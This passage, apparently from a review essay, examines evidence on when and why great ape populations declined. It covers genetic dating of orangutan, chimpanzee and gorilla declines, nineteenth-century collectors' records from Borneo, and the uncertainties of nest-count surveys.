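Rivers may have divided gorillas as well. Western lowland gorillas that live further apart are genetically less alike, which would happen even without barriers. But their mitochondrial differences also increase with the distance a gorilla would have to travel to get around the rivers in between. A regional pattern in the DNA is therefore not enough to identify a refugium.

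Bonobos present the same difficulty. *Genetic Structure of Wild Bonobo Populations* reports that eastern bonobos are genetically closer to western ones than to those in the centre of the range. Rivers alone can't easily explain this. The paper suggests that bonobos dispersed from a limited area, but researchers disagree about whether the forest survived in the middle of the southern Congo Basin or along the Congo River and its main tributaries.

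*The evolutionary origin and population history of the grauer gorilla* proposes that a small group of gorillas moved from the Virunga volcanoes into the highlands north of Lake Kivu around the time of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that ended about 11,700 years ago. As the forests expanded, the group's descendants spread widely and became today's Grauer's gorillas. People had lived in the Congo Basin for tens of thousands of years by then, so if this account is right, the presence of foragers did not stop gorillas from multiplying when the climate favoured them.

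The refugia were probably not permanently isolated from each other. *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics* reports several signs of interbreeding between gorilla subspecies. One is between Grauer's gorillas and the Cross River gorillas of Nigeria and Cameroon, although the two now live on opposite sides of the Congo Basin. Several biases can affect the statistics used to detect interbreeding, but if there was repeated contact, it would be harder to trace each living population to its own refugium.

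Ecologists have tried to map chimpanzee refugia with a climate model. They started with 139,902 records of nests, droppings, footprints and sightings, and thinned them to 1,677 so that no two were within 10 km of each other. They compared the climate and human population density at these places with those at an equal number of random points nearby, and used the differences to predict where chimpanzees could live. They then used reconstructed climates to make the same predictions for 62 dates over the past 120,000 years.

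Conditions remained suitable for chimpanzees in most of the refugia that earlier researchers had proposed, including parts of the Upper Guinea forests, the Cameroon highlands, the mountains of Gabon and the Albertine Rift. The stable areas were larger than on earlier maps, perhaps because chimpanzees can live in dry, savanna-like country as well as forest.

The model is much less informative about people. The available estimates of human population density went back only 12,000 years, so the ecologists used the oldest values for every earlier date. The model therefore has the same human density 100,000 years ago as 12,000 years ago, and cannot show whether a growing human population harmed chimpanzees in between. Annual rainfall was a better predictor of where chimpanzees live now than human density was. But density is a poor measure of hunting, as the history of Borneo's nomads suggests.

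The model also risks circularity, because the ecologists inferred which conditions suit chimpanzees from where they live today (their realized niche). If people had already wiped them out in some habitats, the model would class the climate there as unsuitable, and a loss that people caused would look like an effect of climate. Fossils could provide a check, but the map ends at 32°E, about 400 km west of the Kenyan site where the first chimpanzee fossils were found.

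### When Borneo's orangutans declined

People have logged and farmed the Kinabatangan floodplain in Sabah on a large scale since the mid-1950s. *Genetic Signature of Anthropogenic Population Collapse in Orang-utans* is based on droppings and hair from nests that Goossens and colleagues collected along the river in 2001. They identified 200 orangutans from 14 microsatellites, short repeated sequences that mutate much faster than most DNA. All nine groups they sampled had fewer rare variants than a stable population should have.

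To date the decline, Goossens and colleagues used a program called MSVAR, which assumes that the effective size changed once and estimates the earlier size, the present size and when the change began. Its Bayesian method starts with a broad range of possible values and uses the DNA to work out which are more probable. Because the calculations took so long, they ran them on only two groups, 27 and 26 animals from opposite banks of the river. Both gave nearly the same result, a fall in effective size from about 5,000 to about 30 that began about 210 years ago. The researchers attributed this to recent clearing and fragmentation of the forest.

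Their evidence against an ice-age decline is much stronger than their evidence for logging. In their model, the probability that the decline began more than 10,000 years ago fell from 62% to 1.4% once the DNA was taken into account. But only a little over a third of the probability fell within the last century, and commercial exploitation of Sabah's forests began in 1890. On these figures, the decline more likely started before commercial logging than after it began.

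The true date is probably earlier still, because Goossens and colleagues assumed a generation of eight years, and female orangutans first give birth at almost 15. A more realistic generation of 25 years multiplies every date by about three. This moves the central estimate to about 660 years ago and leaves only about a fifth of the probability after 1890. Goossens and colleagues tried doubling and tripling the generation length and reported that their conclusions held. They can still rule out the ice age as the cause of the decline, but a longer generation considerably weakens their argument that logging caused it.

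Sharma and colleagues extended the analysis to 126 orangutans at six sites across Borneo, using 12 of the same microsatellites and both generation lengths.

| | Kinabatangan, two groups | Six sites across Borneo |
|---|---|---|
| Orangutans used for dating | 53 | 126 |
| Microsatellites | 14 | 12 |
| Earlier effective size | about 5,000 | 5,877–7,213 |
| Recent effective size | about 30 | about 60–200 |
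| Start of decline, 8-year generation | about 210 years ago | 358–1,499 years ago |
| Start of decline, 25-year generation | about 660 years ago* | 1,188–4,685 years ago |

\* Rescaled from the eight-year estimate.

The figures are central estimates, and those for the six sites give the range between sites. The dates depend on the generation length used. The oldest, 1,499 years, is about 187 generations of eight years, but 187 generations of 25 years come to almost 4,700 years. Each estimate is also very uncertain, and the ranges that contain half of the probability run from 144 to 9,175 years across the sites.

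Sharma and colleagues then asked which of four periods best fitted the start of the decline: before hunter-gatherers arrived (100,000 to 40,000 years ago), from their arrival to the first farmers (40,000 to 5,000 years ago), from the first farmers to commercial logging (5,000 to 200 years ago), or the last 200 years. They compared the periods using Bayes factors, which measure how far the data shift the odds towards a hypothesis. Values between 3 and 10 count as substantial support. Only the farming period reached this level, with values of 5.1 to 6.3, while no other period scored above 2.3.

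This places the decline in the period of farming, but farming did not necessarily cause it. People also hunted throughout those 4,800 years, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence that early farmers did much damage to orangutan habitat. The likely cause also depends on the assumed generation length. If a generation is eight years, the decline begins at some sites when iron tools were spreading into Borneo's interior. If it is 25 years, the central estimates for all six sites come before that spread, and long before people in the Kelabit Highlands started clearing forest on a large scale for rice. In that case, large-scale clearing could have deepened the decline but not started it. Hunting is a better candidate because it can reduce orangutan numbers while the forest is still standing.

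The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the data. When Sharma and colleagues reanalysed one of the Kinabatangan groups with 12 microsatellites instead of 14, the estimate became less precise and shifted towards older dates. MSVAR also allows for only one change in population size. Sharma and colleagues describe a study of African elephants that had been through a period of change about 4,000 years ago and heavy poaching in the 1970s. The estimated date was about 2,500 years ago, which matches neither event. Borneo's orangutans may similarly have declined once under early hunters or farmers and again under loggers, and the program could have dated a single decline somewhere between the two.

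Bornean orangutans seem to have recovered from an earlier contraction. Sharma and colleagues cite mitochondrial evidence that all the maternal lines of Bornean orangutans go back to a common ancestor about 176,000 years ago, and that the population then expanded. The researchers who found this evidence inferred that the orangutans had been confined to a refugium during the ice age before last. If so, their recovery supports the argument that a changing climate alone was not enough to cause the later losses.

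Sumatra's orangutans declined much earlier than Borneo's, from about 24 ka. The timing suggests that the Last Glacial Maximum was the cause, but people were probably already on the island, and the date depends on the assumed generation length. If that length were a quarter too long or too short, the decline would have begun at roughly 18 ka, at the end of the coldest period, or 30 ka, well before it. No plausible generation length would move the Bornean decline back to the ice age, so the two species may well have declined for different reasons.

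### When subdivision looks like a collapse

The coalescent calculation assumes that any two animals in the population could have mated. Suppose that orangutans live in 20 valleys, that a few move between valleys in each generation, and that their total number never changes. A geneticist samples one valley. Many pairs of copies there will have a recent common ancestor, because the valley holds few animals. But some copies will have come from migrants, and two copies whose ancestors lived in different valleys cannot coalesce until both lineages are in the same valley, which can take thousands of generations. The sample will therefore contain a mixture of very recent and very old common ancestors, as it would if a large population had crashed.

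Goossens and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because groups on the same side of the Kinabatangan River differ so little. F<sub>ST</sub>, the standard measure of such differences, is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them. It averaged about 0.025, which they considered too low to mimic so steep a crash. This shows that the floodplain was not divided into isolated pockets, but as a whole it could still correspond to one valley in the example. Between Sharma and colleagues' six sites, F<sub>ST</sub> ranged from 0.049 to 0.199.

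Sampling animals from several places offers a partial test, because fewer pairs come from the same valley. This should weaken a false signal but leave a real decline visible. Sharma and colleagues pooled 27 orangutans from three sites in Central Kalimantan, and separately 38 from ten forest fragments along the Kinabatangan. Both pools still indicated a decline, but its estimated size depended heavily on the version of MSVAR. It was more than 300-fold with the earlier version and roughly 3- to 20-fold with the later one, compared with 35- to 111-fold at single sites. Subdivision therefore probably exaggerated the collapse, but it does not easily explain all of it.

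Estimates for chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau can diverge widely. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues used 10 microsatellites to obtain genetic profiles of 143 chimpanzees from droppings in four parks. They also sequenced the whole genomes of five others, four confiscated from private premises and one killed on a road. They ran MSVAR on all the profiles together, then on each park separately. To estimate the present effective size, they used two further methods based on genetic variants that occur together more often than by chance. This happens in a small population when many animals share recent ancestors.

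| Method and sample | Effective size | Start of decline |
|---|---|---|
| MSVAR, all four parks | 10,705–11,910, falling to 4,411–6,510 | 44,596–69,518 years ago |
| MSVAR, Cantanhez (coast) | 10,615–11,644, falling to 566–1,125 | 5,288–12,477 years ago |
| MSVAR, Cufada (coast) | 10,397–11,416, falling to 534–1,225 | 3,612–7,874 years ago |
| MSVAR, Boé (inland) | 7,320–8,555, then 6,716–24,642 | no clear change |
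| Linked variants, all four parks | 146–191 at present | |
| Linked variants, Boé | 133–149 at present | |
| Linked variants, five genomes | 100 or 489 at present | |

The MSVAR ranges give the lowest and highest central estimates from four runs, so the full uncertainty is wider. The two figures for the five genomes come from the same program with one setting changed. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider 489 the better estimate of present size, with a 95% interval of 395 to 583.

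For Boé, MSVAR gives a "present" effective size in the thousands, while another method gives about 140, with no upper limit to its 95% interval. The best estimate for the whole country is about 1,900 chimpanzees, with a range of 923 to 6,121. Because effective size is usually well below the head count, MSVAR's results for Boé and for the four parks together are hard to interpret as the number of animals breeding there today. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest that Guinea-Bissau's chimpanzees once belonged to a much larger population centred on the highlands of neighbouring Guinea, and that the inland groups remained connected to it. The coastal groups may have become separated around 10,000 years ago, when West Africa's climate was unstable, or later as farming spread.

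Another method, PSMC, uses the two copies of DNA in a single animal to estimate effective population size further back in time. The five whole chimpanzee genomes gave similar curves, with a peak around 200,000 years ago and a decline since then. But PSMC cannot distinguish a fall in numbers from a change in how often separate groups exchanged migrants. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think the chimpanzees probably both became fewer and lost contact with each other. Either way, the change began far too early for farming to have caused it.

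The same uncertainty applies to the orangutans, because both Bornean studies relied on MSVAR. In Guinea-Bissau, analysing the four parks together instead of Cantanhez alone moved the estimated start of the decline back by more than 30,000 years. Some of the Bornean dates may therefore reflect when neighbouring populations lost contact rather than when their numbers fell. People could have caused that loss of contact too, by killing the orangutans in the forest between the populations.

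## Historical records: Borneo's orangutans before large-scale clearing

Genetic estimates of when Borneo's orangutans began to decline range from about 200 to nearly 5,000 years ago. Written records also exist for about the past 150 years, because European naturalists went to Borneo to shoot orangutans for museums and noted what they killed. These records suggest that people met orangutans several times more often in the mid-nineteenth century than they do now, even in forest that loggers have barely touched. The records are much less clear about when the decline began and what caused it.

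### The collectors

In *The Malay Archipelago*, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace describes spending nearly nine months in 1855 at a new coal mine near the Sadong River in Sarawak, in northwestern Borneo. He saw his first orangutan a quarter of a mile from the house where he stayed. The orangutans showed little fear of him and often stared down for several minutes before moving off. When he had to walk half a mile or more to fetch his gun, he nearly always returned to find the orangutan in the same tree or within a hundred yards of it.

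Meijaard, Welsh and colleagues gathered more accounts of this kind in *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* (2010). Odoardo Beccari, an Italian botanist, shot or saw 26 orangutans in 37 days. Emil Selenka, a German zoologist, collected about 400 between 1892 and 1895. In 1912, explorers on the Kinabatangan River reportedly saw 35 in a single day.

Large totals can mislead, however. Meijaard and colleagues credit Wallace with 29 orangutans, while his book mentions 17 freshly killed bodies that he examined and two skeletons of animals killed by others. Even 29 in nine months is only one every nine days, not far from what a modern survey might find. But Wallace spent most of his time on insects, a bad ankle kept him indoors for all of July and part of August, and his totals leave out animals he saw but did not shoot. Nobody can calculate a daily rate for Selenka.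 Habinger, Merceron and colleagues (2026), in *Dental Microwear Texture Analysis of the Bornean Orangutans*, studied teeth from the roughly 300 skulls now in Munich and found no surviving field notes or dates of death for individual animals.

### From hunting stories to a trend

To compare past and present, Meijaard and colleagues compiled records of 77 expeditions and surveys on Borneo. The older counts came from hunters' books and museum catalogues. For recent years, they asked 30 researchers how many wild orangutans they had seen and over how many days, leaving out animals that were used to people. They divided the number of orangutans by the number of days. For museum specimens, the result is a minimum, because the catalogues list only animals that the hunter shot and the museum kept.

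They tried to compare like with like by using recent surveys only from protected areas and forest reserves. This left out plantations and badly damaged forest, although researchers had reported high encounter rates in some of those places.

Team size was known for 59 of the expeditions, 43 of which found orangutans. Over the years, trips became shorter and teams tended to become smaller, and either change could reduce the number of orangutans found. Meijaard and colleagues therefore included both, along with the year, in two statistical models. One estimates the chance that an expedition found any orangutans. The other estimates how many it found, using only the expeditions that found at least one.

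| | Chance of finding any orangutan | Number found, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Expeditions | 58* | 43 |
| Later year | lower, not significant (p = 0.09) | lower, significant (p < 0.001) |
| Longer trip | higher, significant (p = 0.002) | higher, significant (p < 0.001) |
| Larger team | lower, not significant (p = 0.19) | higher, not significant (p = 0.34) |

\* This excludes one expedition of 33 people, which was more than twice as large as any other. Including it raises the p-value for the year to 0.17.

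The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if there were no real trend, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. So the evidence is weak that expeditions became more likely to find no orangutans, but strong that successful expeditions found fewer of them.

To estimate the size of the fall, Meijaard and colleagues assumed that the number of orangutans an expedition found was proportional to its length in days, and that the daily rate changed by a constant percentage each year. They estimated 0.51 orangutans a day in 1850 (95% interval 0.23 to 1.13), or about one every two days, and 0.08 a day in 2005 (0.05 to 0.12), or about one every thirteen days. The fall is roughly sixfold, but given the uncertainty in the fitted trend, it could be anywhere from about 2.4-fold to 18-fold. Both rates apply only to expeditions that found at least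 one orangutan, so the rate across all expeditions would be lower in both years.

### Biases in the comparison

A collector who found no orangutans had nothing to send to a museum and little reason to write about the trip, whereas modern researchers routinely report finding none. This difference in reporting makes orangutans look more common in the past than they were. The second model avoids the problem by leaving out unsuccessful expeditions from both periods, but it can't correct for a milder version of this bias, in which a hunter who shot twenty orangutans was more likely to publish than one who shot two.

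Collectors also went where they expected to find orangutans, mostly in the swampy lowlands. Wallace chose the mine partly for this reason. He also had more help than the size of his party suggests, because Chinese miners and indigenous Dayaks came to tell him when they saw an orangutan. He later spent a week at Semabang, where orangutans were supposed to be plentiful, but found only one.

Modern surveyors often look for nests and may miss the orangutans themselves. To check how much this matters, Meijaard and colleagues selected nine surveys from 2002 to 2009 in which teams walked quietly through the forest and counted as many orangutans as they could. The teams found 108 in 724 days, and the surveys averaged 0.18 a day. This is about twice the general estimate for 2005 but only a third of the estimate for 1850, so searching for nests may explain part of the apparent fall, though probably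 not all of it. The comparison is rough because 0.18 appears to be an ordinary average, while the other two estimates come from averaging logarithms, which gives less weight to exceptionally good trips.

Orangutans may also have become better at hiding. Meijaard and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole fall, because orangutans mostly live alone and so cannot learn from seeing companions shot, and because a slow animal seldom escapes once a hunter has spotted it. Their argument is only partly convincing. One of Wallace's orangutans got away after he fired at it, and such an animal has good reason to avoid people. Hunters may also kill the boldest animals first, which would leave a shyer population even if no orangutan learned anything.

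A sixfold fall in encounters does not necessarily mean a sixfold fall in population density. If orangutans gather around the best food when they are numerous, encounters could rise faster than density. Two of the early hunters reported groups of seven, while modern researchers reported groups of at most five. But Wallace never saw two full-grown orangutans together. Meijaard and colleagues also had no old and new counts from the same places, although the surveys before and after 1965 both concentrated on the coastal lowlands. They concluded that they could not estimate past population density.

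### Why hunting rather than clearing?

Meijaard and colleagues think hunting explains the decline best. Their main argument is that encounter rates had already been falling for some 120 years when large-scale deforestation on Borneo intensified in the 1960s and 1970s.

The evidence for this early start is weaker than it sounds, because the data include too few records from between 1900 and the 1960s to test whether the decline became steeper once large-scale clearing began. A model with a constant yearly rate of change will fit a steady decline between an early group of high counts and a late group of low ones, even if most of the fall came after 1960. The model shows that encounters were more frequent in the nineteenth century, but not that they were already falling then.

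A better reason to doubt that clearing was the only cause is that encounter rates are low today even in lightly disturbed forest, while orangutans survive at high density in some heavily disturbed areas. This argument also has limits, because loggers have damaged some protected areas and few protected areas have effective law enforcement. Disease is another possible cause, but nobody has documented an epidemic among wild orangutans.

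Meijaard and colleagues also cite the genetic study of Sabah by Goossens and colleagues as evidence of a recent decline, but that study's dates are based on too short a generation time. The genetic evidence as a whole is consistent with hunting as a cause, but gives little support to the idea that the decline began only in colonial times.

Many Indonesian conservation scientists think habitat loss has done far more damage than killing, according to *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans*. This view is partly compatible with an emphasis on hunting, since clearing can remove whole populations from one area while hunting thins out those in the remaining forest.

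Historical records from Sumatra raise the same problem. *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan* reports that many populations probably disappeared in the twentieth century while forests were still extensive, before commercial logging began there in the 1970s. The timing seems to point to hunting, but people had long been clearing forest for small farms, livestock and firewood, and in the 1930s forest covered only 48% of the colonial district of Tapanoeli.

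### Swamps, nomads and villages

Borneo's swamps had almost no human inhabitants until people began to extract timber and other forest products commercially in the nineteenth century. Meijaard and colleagues assume that the swamps were a refuge for most of the island's orangutans, mainly because few hunters lived there. Once extraction brought people in, villagers and trophy hunters, and later the pet trade, could have reduced the orangutans' numbers.

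Most of the orangutan populations that disappeared before Europeans first described the species' range lived where nomads hunted, generally in the uplands. The soil in these areas is also poorer, so the forest may never have supported many orangutans, in which case hunters would have needed to kill fewer of them to wipe out a population.

Travellers' reports from the Barito River in southern Borneo fit this pattern. In the early twentieth century, te Wechel found that people rarely saw orangutans near villages on the lower river, although the animals were common in hard-to-reach swamps. Carl Lumholtz, who travelled in Borneo between 1913 and 1917, found almost nobody living along the lower reaches and often heard orangutans calling there. Further upriver, there were more people and few orangutans.

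Wallace saw a similar pattern but explained it differently. In the Sadong valley, orangutans were abundant in the tall swamp forest and absent where the ground rose above the reach of the tides. He thought they needed an unbroken canopy to travel without coming down to the ground, and that people had cut up the drier forest with clearings. His observations are as consistent with forest damage by small farmers as with hunting.

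Dayaks lived on hills that rose out of these swamps and planted fruit trees there. Orangutans came to eat the fruit by day and went back to the swamp at night. Villagers treated Wallace as a benefactor because he killed orangutans, which destroyed their crop. A few miles from the mine, men with spears and choppers killed a large male that was feeding by the river. These people had reason to kill orangutans and the weapons to do it, but orangutans were still abundant around them, probably because the animals could retreat into the swamp.

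Selenka's collection suggests that dry forest, like swamp, could hold many orangutans. Selenka collected hundreds of animals in the 1890s, and Habinger and colleagues trace most of the sites to a fairly small area along the Ketungau River, north of the Kapuas in western Borneo, where the forest is mainly dryland.

Local hunting customs may also have protected some populations. Using unpublished interviews, Meijaard and colleagues report that orangutans are absent from most of western Sabah, where people hunted them heavily until recently for meat and medicine. They report that orangutans are common in the east, where the forest is either uninhabited or home to groups with no tradition of hunting primates. But the effect of custom cannot be separated from that of having few people around by looking only at where orangutans live.

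The east has exceptions too. *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia* found at most 0.2 orangutans per square kilometre in the eastern part of one large forest area. People have lived permanently along the lower Segama River for centuries, and orangutans there are scarcest near well-established villages. Past hunting is a plausible explanation, but the surveyed forest was also heavily disturbed.

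### Did head-hunting protect orangutans?

Men from many of Borneo's peoples once raided their neighbours and took heads as trophies. In 1931, a writer named Banks suggested that these raids had protected wildlife, because hunters avoided large areas of forest for fear of meeting a raiding party. When colonial governments enforced a ban on head-hunting, hunters could travel further from their villages, and Banks thought this had led to the rapid loss of the Sumatran rhinoceros from many forests. Meijaard and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened to orangutans. Another suggestion is that people began to collect orangutan heads in place of human ones.

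This is a historical inference, because nobody recorded how far hunters travelled, or how many orangutans lived in the same forest, before and after a ban.

Reed Wadley's *Warfare, Pacification, and Environment* provides a partial check on Banks's explanation. Wadley used Dutch archives and oral histories to trace settlement in the upper Kapuas basin, near the border with Sarawak, between 1823 and 1934. Raids did empty whole districts. The Kantu', one of the peoples there, began leaving the Empanang valley in 1879, partly because of attacks by the Iban, a larger neighbouring people. The valley then stood empty for about a decade. After the fighting died down, people collected and traded more forest products, as Banks's explanation would predict.

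But fear did not keep everyone out of the forest. Officials often accused Iban from the Rejang River of collecting forest products and heads in the upper Kapuas. Such armed parties could have killed orangutans in places that other hunters avoided. Wadley has no data on orangutans and calls the environmental effects of the fighting "difficult to gauge".

The end of head-hunting is also hard to date. The Dutch made a treaty with Iban leaders in 1855, but the raids continued, and attempts to stop them drove more people from their homes. In 1886, an expedition from Sarawak burned about eighty longhouses, the large shared houses where the Iban lived. The region was not calm enough for Dutch troops to leave until the mid-1890s. If orangutan encounters were already falling in the 1850s, peace in this part of Borneo came too late to have started the decline.

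Peace seems to have come earlier where Wallace was hunting. In one Dayak house he slept near baskets of dried human heads, which he described as the trophies of past generations. Orangutans were still plentiful nearby. Either hunters there had not yet made much use of their new freedom to travel, or the end of raiding made less difference than Banks supposed. A proper test would check whether orangutans declined later in river valleys where raiding ended later, but it would need repeated local counts from before and after the raids stopped.

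## Field surveys: how fast ape numbers have fallen

Western chimpanzees declined by about 80% between 1990 and 2014, and Grauer's gorillas by about 77% in the two decades to 2015. Other populations have declined more slowly, and a few have held steady, including the orangutans in the interior of Sabah. Most of these estimates come from repeated surveys of the same places, which the hunters' records from Borneo could not provide. Surveyors rarely see the apes, so they count nests and infer the number of apes, which depends heavily on how long they assume a nest lasts.

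### From nests to apes

Great apes sleep in nests of branches and leaves. Young infants share their mothers' nests, but other apes usually build a new one every night, so a forest contains many more nests than apes. Unlike apes, nests don't move away when researchers approach. At Lagoas de Cufada in Guinea-Bissau, researchers met chimpanzees only ten times in 2011 but recorded 248 nests, according to Carvalho, Marques and Vicente's *Population Status of Pan troglodytes verus in Lagoas de Cufada Natural Park* (2013).

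Surveyors walk along straight lines called transects, ideally laid out in advance so that they do not just follow trails or go where they expect to find apes. They measure how far each nest they see is from the line. They see nearly every nest close to the line but miss many further away. They use the rate at which sightings thin out with distance to estimate an effective detection distance, w, such that the number of nests missed within w equals the number seen beyond it. If they find n nests along L kilometres of transect, the nest density is n/(2wL).

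Nasution, Perwitasari-Farajallah and Utami-Atmoko (2018), in *Declining Orangutans Population in the Unprotected Forest of Batang Toru*, used this method in Hopong forest, part of the small range of the Tapanuli orangutan. They found 37 nests along 6 km of transect, with an effective detection distance of 13.2 metres. The area effectively searched was therefore 0.158 km², which gives a density of about 234 nests per square kilometre.

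The next step converts nests into apes:

ape density = nest density / (p × r × t)

Here p is the share of apes that build nests, r is the number of nests each builder makes per day, and t is the number of days until a nest disappears. Nasution and colleagues used p = 0.9, r = 1.22 and t = 501.5. These values imply about 551 standing nests for every orangutan, so 234 nests per square kilometre meant 0.4 orangutans per square kilometre.

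### How the decay time changes the answer

Carvalho, Marques and Vicente estimated that Lagoas de Cufada had 75.56 chimpanzee nests per square kilometre in 2011. They took the rate of nest building, 1.143 a day, from a study in Taï National Park and estimated that a nest lasted 293.9 days. Each nest-building chimpanzee should have had about 336 nests standing (1.143 × 293.9). Dividing 75.56 by 336 gives 0.22 chimpanzees per square kilometre, or 137 in the park. This figure leaves out infants too young to build nests, so the calculation does not use p, the proportion of chimpanzees that build nests.

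If nests lasted half as long, about 147 days, each chimpanzee would have 168 nests standing at any one time. The same nest density would mean 0.45 chimpanzees per square kilometre, or 274 in the park.

An error of that size is quite possible. The estimated decay time had a standard error of about 173 days, or 58.8% of the estimate. A decay time one standard error lower (121 days) would give 332 chimpanzees, and one standard error higher (467 days) would give 86.

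The published 95% interval for the park, 51 to 390 chimpanzees, does not seem to include the uncertainty in nest decay time. The chimpanzee density has the same coefficient of variation as the nest density, 42.2%. If the errors are independent, including the uncertainty in decay time would raise the coefficient for chimpanzee density to about 72%.

The decay time is so uncertain because the researchers had to infer it from another imprecise estimate. In 2010 they did a marked nest count, in which surveyors tag or remove the nests they find on the first visit, then return every few weeks and count only new ones. Surveyors know how many days have passed between visits, so they don't need a decay time. The count gave an estimate of 0.50 nest builders per square kilometre, who would have built about 0.57 nests a day. Since there were 168 nests standing per square kilometre that year, nests must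 have lasted about 294 days on average.

On these figures, the park had about 311 chimpanzees in 2010 and 137 in 2011. Carvalho, Marques and Vicente attribute the difference to imprecise estimates, not a real change. Someone who saw only the two totals could have reported that the population had halved in a year.

Comparing nest densities between forests can also mislead. *Monitoring Great Ape and Elephant Abundance at Large Spatial Scales* (Stokes, Strindberg and colleagues, 2010) reports 41.2 chimpanzee nests per square kilometre in a large area of northern Congo, little more than half the density at Lagoas de Cufada. But its estimate of 0.41 chimpanzees per square kilometre is nearly twice that for Lagoas de Cufada, because its conversion implies about 100 standing nests per chimpanzee, compared with 336 at Lagoas de Cufada.

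Surveyors also need to agree on when a nest has disappeared. In the Greater Mahale Ecosystem, an area of woodland and forest in western Tanzania, one team estimated 2,620 chimpanzees and another 1,200. The first treated a nest as gone when its leaves had decomposed, which took 97 days, and the second when the whole nest had disappeared, which took 260 days. Carvalho, Stewart and colleagues (2022), in *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem*, think this may explain part of the gap. Either definition can work, as long as surveyors leave out nests that count as gone under the one they chose.

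Estimates of decline are often more reliable than estimates of total numbers because they depend less on knowing how long nests last. If nests last equally long in two surveys of the same forest, half as many nests means half as many apes, whatever the decay time. These estimates can still be wrong if nests start to decay faster, or if apes build more of them after loggers disturb the forest. Nest counts also fall later than ape numbers, since a survey soon after a wave of killings will include nests that the dead apes built.

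### The steepest declines

Kühl, Sop and colleagues (2017), in *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%*, compared two surveys at each of 20 sites in West Africa. They compared nests per kilometre of transect, so they did not need to know how long nests take to decay. Nests had become significantly scarcer at 12 sites. Surveyors estimated a total of 751 chimpanzees in five of the forests in 1990 and none in 2007.

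The overall decline of 80.2% is partly a projection. The time between surveys ranged from about two years at some sites to 24 at another, so Kühl and colleagues calculated an average yearly rate of decline, x, and applied it to the whole period from 1990 to 2014. This gives a total decline of 1 − (1 − x)<sup>24</sup>. For that to equal 80.2%, x must be about 6.5%. Their abstract gives 6%, which would mean a total decline of 77%. At 6.5% a year, a population halves in about ten years, less than half a chimpanzee generation.

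The sites may not represent the whole subspecies well, so an average across them could overstate its decline. Most are in Côte d'Ivoire, where large-scale deforestation and hunting caused chimpanzee numbers to fall sharply, according to Mongabay's *Western chimp numbers revised up to 53000 but development threats loom* (2019). About two-thirds of the remaining western chimpanzees live in Guinea. Some of the surveys were also short, covering only 9 to 12 km of transect, although surveyors are unlikely to have missed surviving populations in all five of the forests where they found none.

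Grauer's gorillas declined about as fast. *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues, 2016) compared surveys from 1994–95, before civil war began in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with surveys from 2011 to 2015. In the lowlands of Kahuzi-Biega National Park, the estimated number of weaned gorillas fell by 87%, from 6,823 to 913. The later estimates are imprecise because the teams found only 16 groups of nests. In the largest area, the 95% interval ran from 206 to 2,134 gorillas, but even its upper end is below the 1994 interval's lower end of 2,995.

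Plumptre and colleagues estimated that 3,800 gorillas remained in the whole subspecies, down from 16,900 in the mid-1990s. Armed groups had made much of the range too dangerous for a full survey, so the researchers used records from rangers and local teams to map where gorillas probably lived. They multiplied this area, 19,700 km², by an average density of 0.193 gorillas per km². The earlier surveys had missed 1,000 to 2,000 gorillas in the Tayna-Usala region. Adding them to the mid-1990s total would make the decline about 79% to 80%.

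### Slower declines

Santika, Ancrenaz and colleagues (2017), in *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo*, estimated that orangutan density on the island fell by 25% in ten years. Density went from about 15 orangutans per 100 km² in 1997–2002 to about 10 in 2009–2015. They combined nest counts from the ground and from helicopters with interviews in villages. Interviews cover more ground at less cost but often miss orangutans. Where orangutans were present, the chance that a villager reported one was 15% for people who entered the forest less than once a month and 21% for those who went more often. The model corrects for these missed sightings and accounts for how long nests last in different forests, from 209 days in peat forest to 266 in mangroves.

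A decline of 25% in ten years is about 2.8% a year. A later model by Voigt and colleagues (2018) estimates a much larger loss, more than 100,000 orangutans in 16 years.

In *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (2018), Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues reported the largest survey of western lowland gorillas. It covered 59 sites in five countries between 2003 and 2013 and took 61,000 person-days of fieldwork. They modelled how density varied across the range and estimated a population of 361,900 gorillas, declining by 2.7% a year.

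In Greater Mahale, Carvalho, Stewart and colleagues estimated that chimpanzees declined by 2.41% a year between 2010 and 2020, or 22% over the decade, to about 3,800. But the researchers walked 422 km of transects in one year and only 23 km in another, and the general effect of year in their model was not significant (p = 0.32). The change over time did differ significantly between north and south. The evidence is therefore stronger for a decline in parts of the region than for this exact rate across the whole population.

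Bonobos are the least well measured. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, a review of diseases that people pass to great apes, describes the bonobo population as declining and of uncertain size.

### Populations that held steady

Simon, Davies and Ancrenaz (2019), in *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times*, compared helicopter surveys of eight orangutan populations from 2002–03 and 2014–17. In the later surveys, observers recorded 96,580 nests along 5,491 km of transects, from which the researchers estimated 9,558 orangutans (95% interval 6,815 to 15,129). The large populations in the interior were stable. About 6,000 orangutans lived in the neighbouring interior regions of Deramakot and Segama, in both logged and unlogged forest. Populations had declined in the east, where oil palm plantations surround the remaining forest.

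Counting from the air adds further error. The researchers had to correct for the two less experienced observers, who missed an estimated 11% and 41% of the nests. The later survey also covered much more of the forest and found scattered groups that the first had missed, which could hide a small decline.

Simon and colleagues used a decay time of 286.3 days, which they describe as the average for two sites. But the decay times they give for those sites, 258 and 399 days, average 328.5. Using 328.5 days would lower the total by about 13%. It would not change the trend, because they used the same decay time for both surveys.

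Sabah's stable populations had already suffered heavy losses. A survey in the mid-1980s suggested up to 21,000 orangutans lived in the state's forest reserves and parks, while the 2002–03 survey estimated 11,000 in 16 major populations. The surveys covered different areas, but Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that Sabah lost more than 10,000 orangutans between 1980 and 2000, when land clearing was at its peak.

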